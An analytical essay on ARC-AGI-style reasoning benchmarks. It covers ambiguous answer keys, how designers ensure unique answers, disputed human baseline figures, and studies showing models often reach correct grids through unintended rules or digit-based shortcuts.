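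The testers' two attempts weaken the argument for ambiguity. An ideal solver would always succeed when there are two equally good answers, and would succeed two times in three when there are three.

AI scores have since risen well above that human average. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry left only ten or eleven of the private competition tasks unsolved. So at most eleven of those tasks can have an answer key that no sensible solver would produce. More tasks could be ambiguous, because a system can submit both defensible answers or learn the designers' habits from the many public tasks.

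Tasks that a strong system fails are worth checking for mistakes or a second defensible answer. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* describes a solver that produces many candidate answers and has a judge choose among them. The solver failed on 39 test inputs from the public evaluation set. For 21 of these, no candidate was correct. For 17, the judge chose other candidates over a correct one, and for the remaining input the solver stopped too early.

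A faulty answer key would most likely be among the 21 tasks, but many of those seem simply hard. In 88e364bc, for example, the solver has to read a legend that encodes directions of movement and then simulate the movement in several separate areas. Ambiguous tasks are more likely to be among the 17, where the system had the designer's answer available but chose another. A person could check each of these by seeing whether any demonstration rules out the answer the judge preferred.

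## How designers try to leave only one answer

Sharpe and maxficco found second interpretations of tasks that had been public for years. The most direct way for designers to remove this ambiguity before publication is to write a better set of demonstrations.

### Adding and changing demonstrations

A new demonstration eliminates a rival rule only if the rival gives the wrong output for it. In the task where a solver could fill either rectangles or 4 by 4 squares, another 4 by 4 patch would have been useless because both rules would fill it. So the designer has to look for features that always occur together in the demonstrations and add a demonstration in which they don't.

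Leaving only one answer gets harder as tasks get more complex. In one kind of task that *ARC-AGI-2* describes, the solver stacks shapes on one side of the grid, and the correct side depends on a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline. If the shapes with red outlines also happened to be the largest, a rule about size would fit just as well.

A designer can also change the test input instead of the demonstrations. If every patch in the test input also measured 4 by 4, both rules would give the same grid and no solver would be marked wrong unfairly. But a correct answer would no longer show which rule the solver had used. Adding a demonstration that contradicts the unintended rule is better, because that rule is then incorrect and the test input can still reveal solvers that follow it.

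Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) describe in *ARCANA* how they tried to leave only one answer to each task across a whole test. The test has 200 tasks in the ARC format, each with three to five demonstrations and each imitating something from the real world. In one task, ice melts where it touches hot water. In another it melts only in sunlight, and in a third only where no glass above it blocks the light, so someone who recognises melting ice still needs the demonstrations to find out what melts it.

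For each task, Chen and colleagues looked for other rules that might seem plausible, then added or changed demonstrations until those rules failed. They concede that a single designer can't be sure of finding every such rule. When several rules still fit, they choose the one they consider most natural to people, meaning the one closest to everyday concepts and easiest to think about. In their example, a clock task, "rotate the hour hand by 90°" and "rotate the pointer on the right dial by 90°" may both fit every demonstration. They prefer the hour-hand rule because it fits the idea of a clock. The answer key still contains only one grid, so any other grid is marked wrong.

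Whether this is fair depends on the test input. If the hour hand is on the right dial there too, both rules give the same answer and the choice doesn't affect the grade. If it's on the left dial, a solver can be marked wrong for following a rule that fits everything it has seen, although one demonstration with the dials swapped would have shown which rule was intended. Chen and colleagues say that if they found a plausible answer that differed from the key, they would revise the task and test it again rather than accept both answers. This policy is sound, but it depends on someone producing the rival answer and persuading them that it is plausible.

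Which answer seems natural also depends on the solver. Chollet kept learned knowledge out of ARC's priors, whereas ARCANA relies on it. The most extreme case is a task based on Kepler's second law, which says that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The solver has to work out where the line ends up after sweeping the same area again. Grids show ellipses and slanted lines poorly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the crooked lines in some of the grids might suggest more than one answer. To make the answer unique, they rely on the convention that every line the solver has to work out is straight. Only one of the six people who tried the task solved it, and Chen and colleagues call it a little far-fetched.

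After the study, the researchers showed participants the answer keys, and nobody reported that a task was ambiguous. This is only weak evidence that each task has one answer, because only a handful of people tried each task, and a person who has just missed an answer may well accept the official one as what they should have seen.

### Trying the tasks on people

ARC Prize tested candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 on a much larger group. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people worked through them in 90-minute sessions on computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for taking part, plus $5 for each task they solved. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, ARC Prize discarded a task as too hard unless at least two people solved one or more of its test inputs within their first two attempts.

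How much this requirement can achieve depends on how many people try each task. The foundation's summary of *ARC-AGI-2* gives an average of about 9 or 10 participants per task. The technical paper reports 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, which is only 7.3 attempts per input. Dividing the same attempts by the 1,417 tasks in the summary gives 9.5, so the two sources would agree if the summary counted a person twice for trying both test inputs of a task.

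Suppose that a fraction p of all possible testers would produce the grid in the key. The chance that at least two out of n testers do so is

1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1)

The middle term is the chance that nobody succeeds, and the last is the chance that exactly one person does. For a few values of p this gives:

| Testers who would produce the key's grid | Chance of passing with 9 testers | With 7 testers |
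|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 9 | 26% | 18% |
| 1 in 3 | 86% | 74% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 94% |

The first row shows that the requirement works well against random mistakes in the key. Hardly anyone will reproduce such a mistake, so the task will almost certainly fail. The requirement works less well when the mistake is one that people tend to make themselves. In task 50f325b5, for example, a solver who overlooks one corner of a demonstration arrives at the grid in the key.

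The second row is a criticism of the foundation from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. A task that only one person in nine would solve can still pass if two such people happen to be among its testers. The essay counts more than 300 candidate tasks that fewer than two people solved, so some similarly hard tasks probably passed.

The requirement in the last row matters most for ambiguity. If a task has two equally good answers and each tester submits one at random, about half will match the key, or more with a second attempt, and the task will nearly always pass. So the requirement shows that people can reach the designer's answer, but it rarely screens out tasks that have a second, equally good answer.

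It also accepted partial success, so a task with two test inputs could pass even if nobody had solved both. ARC Prize addressed this in the evaluation sets by having two more testers complete every task. It also corrected a handful of demonstrations containing stray cells that the testers had known to ignore.

Chen and colleagues applied the two-person standard to ARCANA with one attempt per person, and 93.5% of the tasks met it. They kept the other 13 because, they argued, failure on a task that depends on an unfamiliar analogy may only show that none of the six or so people assigned to it knew the subject. Keeping them makes a perfect score a less meaningful target, because nobody has shown that a second person can solve each one.

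### Why solvers get two attempts

ARC-AGI-2 lets solvers answer twice, partly because its designers knowingly left some tasks ambiguous. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the test, it said that some tasks have "explicit ambiguity" and need two guesses, and that a second guess also allows for ambiguity or mistakes the designers overlooked.

The arithmetic for an ideal solver is simple. Let a be the share of tasks that have two equally good answers, only one of which is in the key. With one attempt, the solver gets all of the other tasks and half of these, for an expected score of

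(1 − a) + a/2 = 1 − a/2

Sharpe found eight ambiguous tasks among 400, or 2%. If each of the eight had exactly two good answers, a perfect solver's expected score would be 99% with one attempt and 100% with two, because it could submit both answers. If 20% of the tasks were ambiguous in this way, the second attempt would add ten percentage points instead of one.

A second attempt helps less when the answer key is wrong. The solver is marked correct only if it guesses the mistake, and a solver that understands the task has no reason to submit a grid that breaks the rule.

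Real solvers also gain from a second attempt on tasks that have no flaws. A solver that gets each task right 60% of the time, independently on each try, will score 84% with two tries. Some of that gain comes from correcting slips, but some can come from hedging against a misreading. In maxficco's task, a solver may first submit a grid with the longer line on top, then add the designer's version, with the vertical line on top, as a fallback. It gets full marks even though it considered the unintended rule more likely, and its score is the same as that of a solver that submitted the designer's grid first.

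More attempts make the effect larger. Chen and colleagues ran several language models twelve times on each ARCANA task and counted a task as solved if any run was right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (2025) solved 48% of the tasks by this measure, but only 17% of its individual answers were correct. People had a single attempt, and 58% of their answers were correct.

Official scoring for *ARC-AGI-2* allows two attempts at each test input, though its GitHub instructions still mention Chollet's original three. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) explains that a task's score is the share of its test inputs answered correctly, and the overall score is the average across tasks. A solver that gets one of a task's two test inputs right therefore earns half a point for that task.

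That paper also shows that a second attempt can take a lot of computing time. Competition entries have twelve hours on four graphics processors for 240 hidden tasks, with about 340 test inputs. In that time, the open model Qwen3.8-27B can generate about 62,000 tokens (word fragments) per input, which is enough for a long first attempt at every input but not for a second one of the same length. A model that finds two readings while working on a task can write out both grids with few extra tokens, but one that has settled on a single reading would have to start again and may not have the time.

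### The dispute over the human score of 100%

ARC Prize's leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 includes a "Human Panel" with a score of 100%. Readers can easily take this as the score a competent person would get. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* describes the gap between its solver's score of 72.9% on the semi-private tasks and the human panel's score as substantial headroom.

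*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* objects that the 100% human figure for ARC-AGI-2 isn't any one person's score. The figure means that at least two testers solved each task, at least in part. ARC Prize had removed the tasks that didn't meet this condition, so the panel's score had to be 100%. For ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, the leaderboard lists 98%, which is one person's score on all 100 private tasks.

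Even without removing any tasks, a group that gets credit whenever at least two members solve a task scores far higher than its members do individually. If nine people each had a 60% chance of solving any given task, 99.6% of the tasks would be solved by at least two of them. To get a comparable figure for machines, one would run nine models and give credit whenever at least two succeeded.

The essay's own estimate of the average person's score is based on a chart in the technical paper, which shows that about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. Dividing by nine testers gives 53%, but the result is sensitive to the number of testers. The paper's totals imply 7.3 attempts per test input, which would give 66%. ARC Prize's launch post gives an average of 60%, which would correspond to eight testers. The essay's estimate may therefore be several points too low, but on any of these figures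 the average tester missed at least a third of the tasks.

People miss a lot of tasks on the related tests too:

| Test | Attempts | Average human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public training tasks | 3 | 76% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation tasks | 3 | 64% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | 2 | 60% (ARC Prize) or 53% (the essay) |
| ARCANA | 1 | 58% |

The ARC-AGI-1 figures come from the online workers in *H-ARC*. An earlier study found 83.8%, but it used only 40 of the training tasks, which are easier than the evaluation tasks. The *H-ARC* workers had little financial reason to persevere, since they earned $10 for attempting five tasks and could get a $1 bonus if they had solved one that the researchers picked at random. The groups and conditions differ too much to rank the tests, but a human average of around 60% is clearly not unique to ARC-AGI-2.

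It is harder to tell whether people missed so many tasks because the tasks were difficult or because some had several valid answers. The essay suggests a third reason, that some testers gave up early. They had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so they could earn the most by skipping anything that looked hard. The technical paper counts any task viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, which would turn many skips into failures. But the times in the paper suggest that quick skips were a minority of failures. The median time was 2.3 minutes for all attempts and 2.2 minutes for successful ones, so the median failure must have lasted at least 2.3 minutes, or the overall median would have been lower.

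Other results in *ARC-AGI-2* count against widespread ambiguity. Accuracy varied considerably between testers, and faster testers tended to be more accurate. If most failures had come from choosing between two equally good answers, fast and slow testers would have failed about equally often, so skill or effort must explain a good part of the difference.

The errors people make on ARC-AGI-1 support this conclusion. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues traced very few of the errors they could reproduce to a rule that fits every demonstration. In ARCANA, carelessness was a common cause. Chen and colleagues judged that 10.6% of all answers expressed the right rule but had one or two wrong cells, for example because the participant forgot to erase a falling object from its old position. These made up about a quarter of the answers that failed exact matching, though one person made all the judgements.

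None of this establishes whether an individual task is ambiguous or just hard. To tell, an evaluator would have to look at the wrong grids. People tend to go wrong in many different ways on a hard task, but on an ambiguous one their wrong answers should cluster on one alternative grid, and the rule behind that grid should fit every demonstration. Clustering alone isn't enough, because people sometimes make the same mistake, as they did with the "rightmost shape" rule.

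### What later AI scores add

The essay predicted that no system would ever score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, so at most about five of the 120 semi-private tasks can have answer keys that solvers cannot reach.

The score also limits how many tasks can have three equally good answers. An ideal solver with two attempts would miss a third of those tasks on average, so if they made up half the test, it would average about 83%. A score of 95.8% allows for about one such task in eight, assuming average luck and no other mistakes.

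Tasks with two good answers are much harder to rule out, because a solver can submit both. If GPT-6.2 always chose one reading and had no better than an even chance of matching the designer's, its score would mean that at most about 8% of tasks have two good answers. Otherwise there could be many more. The high AI scores therefore support the essay's preferred explanation, that most of the tasks people missed were hard but had a good answer, but they don't show that the designers removed the ambiguity.

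The ARC-AGI-1 scores in the same table are more suspicious. Ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between June and November 2026 scored exactly 98.5%, and no entry scored higher. With 100 semi-private tasks, each missed one and a half tasks. Models trained by different companies should make different occasional mistakes, and at least one of the ten should have scored 99% or 100% by now. They are probably all failing on the same one or two tasks. Those tasks may be very hard, but models at this level solve nearly everything else in the set, so a wrong answer key or a second good answer that all the models prefer is at least as likely. The 1.5% they miss is close to the 1.3% of public evaluation tasks whose answer keys Sharpe originally doubted.

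## Models that follow an unintended rule, and how they are graded

Deliège and colleagues point out that ARC-like tests come with answer grids but no written rules, which makes it hard to check whether even a high-scoring model has learned the logic the designer intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* by having three models write a rule along with each grid, then judging the rules by hand. Later versions of the paper are titled *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*.

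### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

The study tested three reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 480 test inputs of ConceptARC. For each test input, the model started a new conversation, received the demonstrations as rows of digits, and had one attempt. The prompt came from ARC Prize's evaluation of o3-preview and required the rule in words and the output grid in a single reply. In the main comparison, the models had a medium reasoning budget and could write and run Python code.

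A program compared the grids with the answer key, and people graded the rules. One team member labelled each rule as intended, unintended or incorrect by comparing it with the one ConceptARC's designers had in mind. A second member reviewed the label, and the team discussed any disagreements. When four raters labelled the same sample independently, any two of them agreed on about 85% of the rules.

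The human rules came from unpublished records of the 2023 ConceptARC experiment. Its online participants saw the grids as pictures, drew their answers in an editor, and described the rule they had used. The experimenters collected these descriptions only for right answers.

Two of the tasks show what the raters had to decide:

| Task | A person's rule | o3's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top and bottom objects | Copy the grid, then take away the highest and lowest shapes | Remove any object that touches the highest or lowest non-empty row |
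| Extract an object from a patterned background | Take the shape that lies on the pattern and give only that shape | Find the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, crop the smallest rectangle that contains it, and set everything else to 0 |

The raters judged both o3's rule and the person's rule as intended for the task of removing the top and bottom objects, although they differ slightly. If two objects were level at the top of a grid, o3's rule would remove both, while the person's wording doesn't specify what to do.

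For the extraction task, the raters accepted the person's rule but labelled o3's as unintended. The model's rule fits all three demonstrations because the object never touches the top row or the left column, where all the background colours appear. If the object touched the top edge, its colour would appear in the first row and the rule would extract nothing, although a person would still see the object.

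### The rules behind right and wrong grids

With digits and Python, o3 got 363 of the 480 grids right, or 75.6%, slightly more than the 73% people got on a single attempt. Gemini got 60.4% right and Claude 55.0%.

Beger and colleagues report the labels separately for right and wrong grids, and multiplying turns these figures into shares of the whole test. For example, 72.7% of o3's right grids came with the intended rule. Since 0.756 × 0.727 = 0.55, o3 had both the intended rule and the right grid on 55% of the test inputs. The same calculation gives the other combinations:

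| Rule and mark | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, marked right | 55.0% | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| Unintended, marked right | 15.8% | 5.2% | 11.9% |
| Incorrect, marked right | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Intended, marked wrong | 2.3% | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Unintended, marked wrong | 12.7% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Incorrect, marked wrong | 8.8% | 16.3% | 25.8% |
| Rule missing or unclear | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.5% |

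About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. For o3, the score is about 21 percentage points higher than the share of inputs on which the model grasped and applied the intended rule.

Of o3's 117 wrong grids, 61 (52%) came with an unintended rule that fits every demonstration, and only 42 came with a rule that fails on at least one demonstration.

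That 52% share is far higher than the 6.7% that LeGris and colleagues found for Qwen3.5-27B on ARC-AGI-1. The models and tasks differ, but the difference in method probably explains much of the gap. LeGris and colleagues edited a program for the intended rule, which will seldom produce a rule based on a quite different idea, whereas the raters in the ConceptARC study could recognise any rule. But those raters judged rules written in words, and a loosely worded rule may seem to fit a demonstration on which a program would fail. The 6.7% is therefore probably too low and the 52% somewhat too high.

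When o3 stated the intended rule, 96% of its grids were right, compared with 55% when it stated an unintended rule and 35% when it stated an incorrect one. Hard inputs may explain part of this gap, since they make a model more likely both to miss the intended rule and to make mistakes drawing the grid.

Claude and o3 stated the intended rule about equally often, for 276 and 275 inputs, but o3 got 99 more grids right. About half of that lead came from unintended rules that happened to produce the right grid. The other half came from o3 carrying out the intended rule more reliably, though some of Claude's errors in doing so were only formatting errors.

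### What more reasoning changed

Beger and colleagues also labelled o3's rules at a lower reasoning effort. Converting their percentages into counts gives the following for digit input without Python:

| o3's answers to 480 inputs | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 257 | 262 |
| Unintended rule | 99 | 136 |
| Incorrect rule | 118 | 81 |
| Rule missing or unclear | 6 | 1 |
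| Grids marked right | 328 | 370 |

With more reasoning, o3 produced 37 fewer incorrect rules and 37 more unintended ones, while the number of intended rules hardly changed. Its score still rose by almost nine percentage points, and nearly half of the additional correct grids came with unintended rules.

One would expect this if o3 used the extra time to test possible rules against the demonstrations and stopped at the first one that fit.

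The table compares single runs, but o3 doesn't always give the same kind of rule for the same input. When the researchers ran 48 of the inputs three times, o3's rule received the same label in all three runs for only 54% of them, although the overall share of each label stayed fairly steady. Across all its digit-input runs, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 inputs (86%). So it could often find the intended rule for an input even if it gave a different one in a particular run.

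### Recurring kinds of unintended rule

Some unintended rules depend on which digit stands for which colour, so only a solver that reads digits could come up with them. Most other kinds replace a concept with something easier to calculate.

One ConceptARC task shows overlapping shapes, and the solver has to identify the one at the bottom. Claude instead picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This often works, because a shape on top hides some of the cells below it. The rule fails when a hollow 5 by 5 frame lies on a solid 7 by 7 square. The frame has 16 cells in an area of 25, a density of 0.64. The square still shows 33 of its 49 cells, a density of 0.67, so Claude's rule would pick the frame.

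Other rules depend on neighbouring cells instead of objects. In an "inside and outside" task, Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it was next to a black area connected to the edge of the grid. This is close to a proper definition of "outside", but it applies to single cells, so it would remove the eight outer cells of a solid 3 by 3 magenta square outside the container and leave the middle one. In a "clean up" task, o3 recoloured each cell to match the majority of its four neighbours. That removes isolated specks, but a plain majority vote would also erase the end of a line one cell wide.

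A model may also describe the demonstrations case by case without finding what they have in common. In one "complete shape" task, a grey template shows what the finished shape should look like. The rule o3 gave did not use the template and instead linked each finished shape to the number of coloured cells in that demonstration. The rule also deleted the most frequent colour, which happened to be grey in every demonstration.

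Sometimes the demonstrations leave so few plausible outputs that a model can be right by chance. In a "horizontal and vertical" task, the answer is a cyan line along the top or right side, depending on the orientation of the parts of a shape. But o3 used a rule based on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. Such a rule will be right about half the time, because a solver that understands the format of the answer has only two of the many possible grids to choose from. ConceptARC's three test inputs per task help somewhat, since a solver that guesses between two outputs will get all three right only one time in eight.

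Models also write rules so elaborate that it's hard to imagine a person proposing them. Asked to extract one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 wrote a five-step procedure that included removing the background from each row, finding the shortest sequence that repeats along the row, trimming the rows to a common width, and then finding the shortest repeating block of rows. The procedure isolates one copy in every demonstration. Beger and colleagues suspect that models resort to such rules when simpler patterns have failed.

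Unintended rules were much more common for some concepts than others. With digit input, they made up about 30% of the rules that fit the demonstrations, averaged over the 16 concepts. The share was 71% for the concept with overlapping shapes, 52% for "clean up" and 45% for "horizontal and vertical". Few of the rules for overlapping shapes mentioned depth.

These are plausible places for shortcuts. Recognizing depth or noise depends on seeing a group of cells as one object, even when something covers or interrupts it, and such groups don't stand out in rows of digits. o3 also fell furthest behind people on the "clean up" tasks, where it got 47% of grids right and people got 89%. But that gap isn't only about rules, because these tasks also require copying most of a large grid without a mistake. On "count" tasks, whose answers are often a single row or column, o3 scored 80% and people 61%.

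### How people's rules compare

The researchers counted words in 2,456 human rules and 914 rules from the three models to check whether people and models describe the tasks differently. All the rules accompanied correct answers, and the models had received the grids as digits. People's rules were considerably more likely to contain words for objects, such as "shape", "square" or "line". The models' rules were more likely to contain words for parts of the grid, such as "cell", "row" or "value".

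The models also used object words much less in their unintended rules than in their intended ones. People's unintended rules showed no such drop, which suggests that people who miss the designer's rule usually still think in terms of objects. But the researchers chose which words to count after reading the rules, and regard the analysis as preliminary.

People saw pictures while the models saw digits, which could explain some of the difference between them. Someone who had to work from rows of numbers might also write about rows and values, and might use some of the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that earlier claims about humanlike abstraction in AI relied on scores obtained with digits, and that they are asking what those scores show. That is a good answer to anyone who treats a high score as proof of humanlike reasoning, but it doesn't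 establish that models would form more unintended rules than people under the same conditions. The word counts are especially weak evidence for that claim.

LeGris and colleagues compared programs fitted to people's and models' wrong answers on ARC-AGI-1. The programs for people's errors contained an added arithmetic step about 5% of the time, compared with 10% to 16% for the models. People more often left out a single drawing or recolouring step. A classifier using such features could tell the weaker models' errors from human ones, but it couldn't reliably do so for the two model settings that were more accurate than people. The better models' mistakes may therefore be getting more like ours, although these models still tended to fail on different tasks than people did.

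The human figure of 7% is uncertain too, because the raters couldn't classify 19% of the rules that people gave for right answers, which were either too vague or contained nothing useful. Leaving those rules out raises the share of unintended and incorrect rules to 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as for o3 and Gemini. That is very unlikely, since vague descriptions are often only careless. If they were three times as likely to be unintended or incorrect as the other rules, the share would be only about 12%.

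The experimenters didn't collect rules for people's wrong answers, so the rules behind o3's 61 wrong grids can't be compared with people's. The study supports the claim that people who get the right grid usually have the intended rule, but it can't show how often people go wrong by following a rule that fits everything they have seen.

### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

A defender of the models could argue that following an unintended rule isn't an error if the rule fits every demonstration, because the demonstrations are the solver's only evidence of what the designer intended. On this view, a solver whose grid matches the answer key has met the test's requirements.

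When grading, an evaluator has no reason to take points away from o3 for describing a correct transformation in terms of colours and rows. Beger and colleagues also accept that reasoning unlike a person's can be an advantage, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences. But the mark can be misleading when it is used to predict what the model will do next. The extraction rule fails as soon as the object touches the top edge, a change that most people wouldn't notice. A score that counts this rule as a success will overestimate how well the model handles objects in other tasks.

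The grader was probably right to reject most of the 61 wrong grids. Few people would defend a vote among neighbouring cells as the meaning of "remove the noise", and only a small number of ConceptARC's test inputs are known to be ambiguous. But nobody has checked each grid to see whether a sensible person could defend it, because the raters were asked whether each rule captured the designer's concept, not whether it was defensible.

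The designer's rule isn't always a good standard either. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) discusses a task with 3 by 3 grids, where the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. Michael Hodel, who designed arc-dsl, wrote a program that generates more examples of the task. His version also allows wider grids. It divides them into three regions and colours each row according to which region contains the differently coloured cell. This rule fits the demonstrations, but a solver would have little reason to think of it.

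The researchers asked several models to write programs for 400 tasks and then ran the programs on examples from Hodel's broader generators. Only about 3% passed. This does not show that the models misunderstood the other 97% of the tasks. A fairer test is whether a rule still works on new grids that closely resemble the demonstrations, including grids in which an object has moved or changed colour. Several of o3's unintended rules fail even this test.

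### Models from 2026

The models in the ConceptARC study are now old, and a newer model might use the intended rule more often. The closest later studies test whether a model's understanding extends beyond a single grid, but they don't sort written rules into intended and unintended ones.

*PotARCin* tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Besides producing the usual answer grid, each model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new input-output pairs follow it, make up a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from an output to a possible input. The researchers checked each program on the original examples and about 300 similar ones. They also built P-ARC, a set of 50 new tasks, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers in training.

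On the training tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 got 87.6% of the grids right but wrote a correct program for only 66.8% of the tasks. It therefore got the grid right without a correct program on at least almost 21% of the tasks, or about 24% of those where its grid was right.

| | Right grids, ARC-AGI-1 | Correct programs | Right grids without one, at least | Right grids, P-ARC | Correct programs | Right grids without one, at least |
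|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 13% | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 11% | 45% | 12% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 24% | 64% | 25% | 61% |

These minimums aren't estimates of how often the models followed an unintended rule, because the models wrote the programs in separate conversations, mostly at low reasoning effort, and a solver can complete a sudoku-like grid without being able to program a method for every such grid. But faulty code explains few of the failures, since 84% of the failed programs for the training tasks, across all five models, ran and returned at least one wrong grid. So the 2025 models probably still gave some right answers without a general rule, and the problem looks worse on tasks they hadn't seen.

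A model can also have the right rule and fail to stick to it. The researchers looked at cases in which a model wrote a program that solved the original examples but then gave a wrong answer when it had to use the rule in another way. On the training tasks, the wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time. If the model had been consistently following one unintended rule, the two should have agreed much more often. Many of the failures must come from working out the rule afresh in each conversation, or from applying it carelessly.

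In the judging test, models were generally worst at rejecting wrong answers that people had produced, and on P-ARC they accepted between 47% and 71% of them. Some of these answers may follow another rule that fits the demonstrations, as the researchers acknowledge, so accepting them could be sensible.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tests, on a larger set of tasks, how well solving one test input predicts solving the others in the same task. The team generated 1,600 new tasks for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs. Reviewers found that 6.2% of the tasks were inconsistent or ambiguous, and the team corrected these before testing the models. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of all test inputs. It solved at least one input on 93% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23%.

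A solver that understood each task either completely or not at all would solve 63% of inputs and would solve all ten inputs on 63% of tasks. If its correct answers were instead spread at random over all the inputs, it would solve all ten on only about 1% of tasks. Qwen falls between these two cases, so solving one input is some evidence that it will solve the next, but far from a guarantee.

The unsolved inputs aren't all evidence of unintended rules. Qwen answered each input in a separate reply, so it could use a different rule each time. Slips also add up, so a model that always found the intended rule but got one grid in ten wrong would solve all ten inputs on only 35% of tasks.

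Mondorf and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations, using the small image-based network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*. Trained on three demonstrations per task, the network solved 18% of the test inputs and got all ten right on 2% of tasks. With 24, it solved 77% of the inputs and got all ten right on 58% of tasks, more than twice Qwen's share. The extra demonstrations gave the network both more practice and more evidence against shortcuts, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Still, the result fits the view that three examples are often too few to keep a model from learning the wrong rule.

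## What changes when grids are given as digits, symbols or pictures

The digits in an ARC grid have a natural order and are each odd or even, unlike the colours they stand for. A rule based on order or parity can fit every demonstration without the designer noticing, so a task can have more possible interpretations when its grids are given as digits than when they are shown as colours.

### Rules about colour numbers

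In one "above and below" task from ConceptARC, each of the two demonstrations has a main colour and a second colour that is out of place. The rule o3 gave was to start from each cell with the largest colour number and move straight up, replacing the other colour with the largest-numbered one until reaching a gap. Beger and colleagues labelled this rule as unintended. It doesn't refer to anything being out of place, but it fits both demonstrations because the out-of-place colour happens to have the higher number in each.

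In a made-up example, a column reads 3, 3, 3, 5 from top to bottom, and the rule turns the three cells above the 5 into 5s. If we swap the two colours, the column reads 5, 5, 5, 3, and a person would turn everything into 3s. But o3's rule leaves the column unchanged, because no 3 is above a 5.

Coincidences like this arise easily. If a designer picks two colours at random for each demonstration, the out-of-place colour will have the higher number in both of two demonstrations a quarter of the time, and the lower number in both another quarter. So half of such tasks allow a rule based on "largest" or "smallest". A third demonstration reduces the share to a quarter. A solver using such a rule would still pick the right colour on half of new test inputs.

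Other models used colour numbers too. In the task of removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, used the lower colour number to break ties, and removed the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 took the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by number and chose the second smallest. Its grid was correct, but the rule can fail. It gives 5 for both 2, 5, 7 and 5, 2, 7, although the middle colour in the second row is 2.

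### Swapping digits for symbols

After seeing many rules of this kind, Beger and colleagues ran a preliminary test on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark, 2 an ampersand and so on, and left the prompt unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then attempted each version twice at medium reasoning effort:

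| Test and run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

GPT-5.2 scored lower on average when grids were given as symbols, by about 14 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 on ARC-AGI-2. Repeated runs with the same encoding differed by less than 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the ARC-AGI-1 gap, which is about 55 of 400 tasks. The ARC-AGI-2 gap is only nine or ten of 120 tasks.

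Beger and colleagues infer that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the digits, meaning that training on ARC tasks has made it better with this format than with equivalent ones. They make a separate claim that it may be using numerical shortcuts, but these probably explain only a small part of the drop. In total, about 16% of o3's answers on ConceptARC combined a right grid with an unintended rule, and only some of those rules involved colour numbers. A model that can't use a shortcut may also find the intended rule instead.

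A third possibility is that the symbols are harder to work with, because the way text is split into tokens affects how well a model can handle it. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) found that models did better on tasks with digits than on matched tasks with letters or words. The effect can be hard to predict. In *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), models had to locate an X in a grid of dots, and removing the spaces between the dots improved their accuracy, probably because long runs of dots then merged into single tokens. Merging would be less helpful in ARC, where a solver has to track individual cells.

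People who build ARC solvers have had to work around this. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) spaced the digits differently for each family of models, to keep each cell to one token where possible. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes a solver that cut its model's vocabulary from over 120,000 tokens to 64, partly to avoid tokens that combine several digits. Beger and colleagues don't report how GPT-5.2 splits the two versions of their grids into tokens, so their test can't rule out this explanation.

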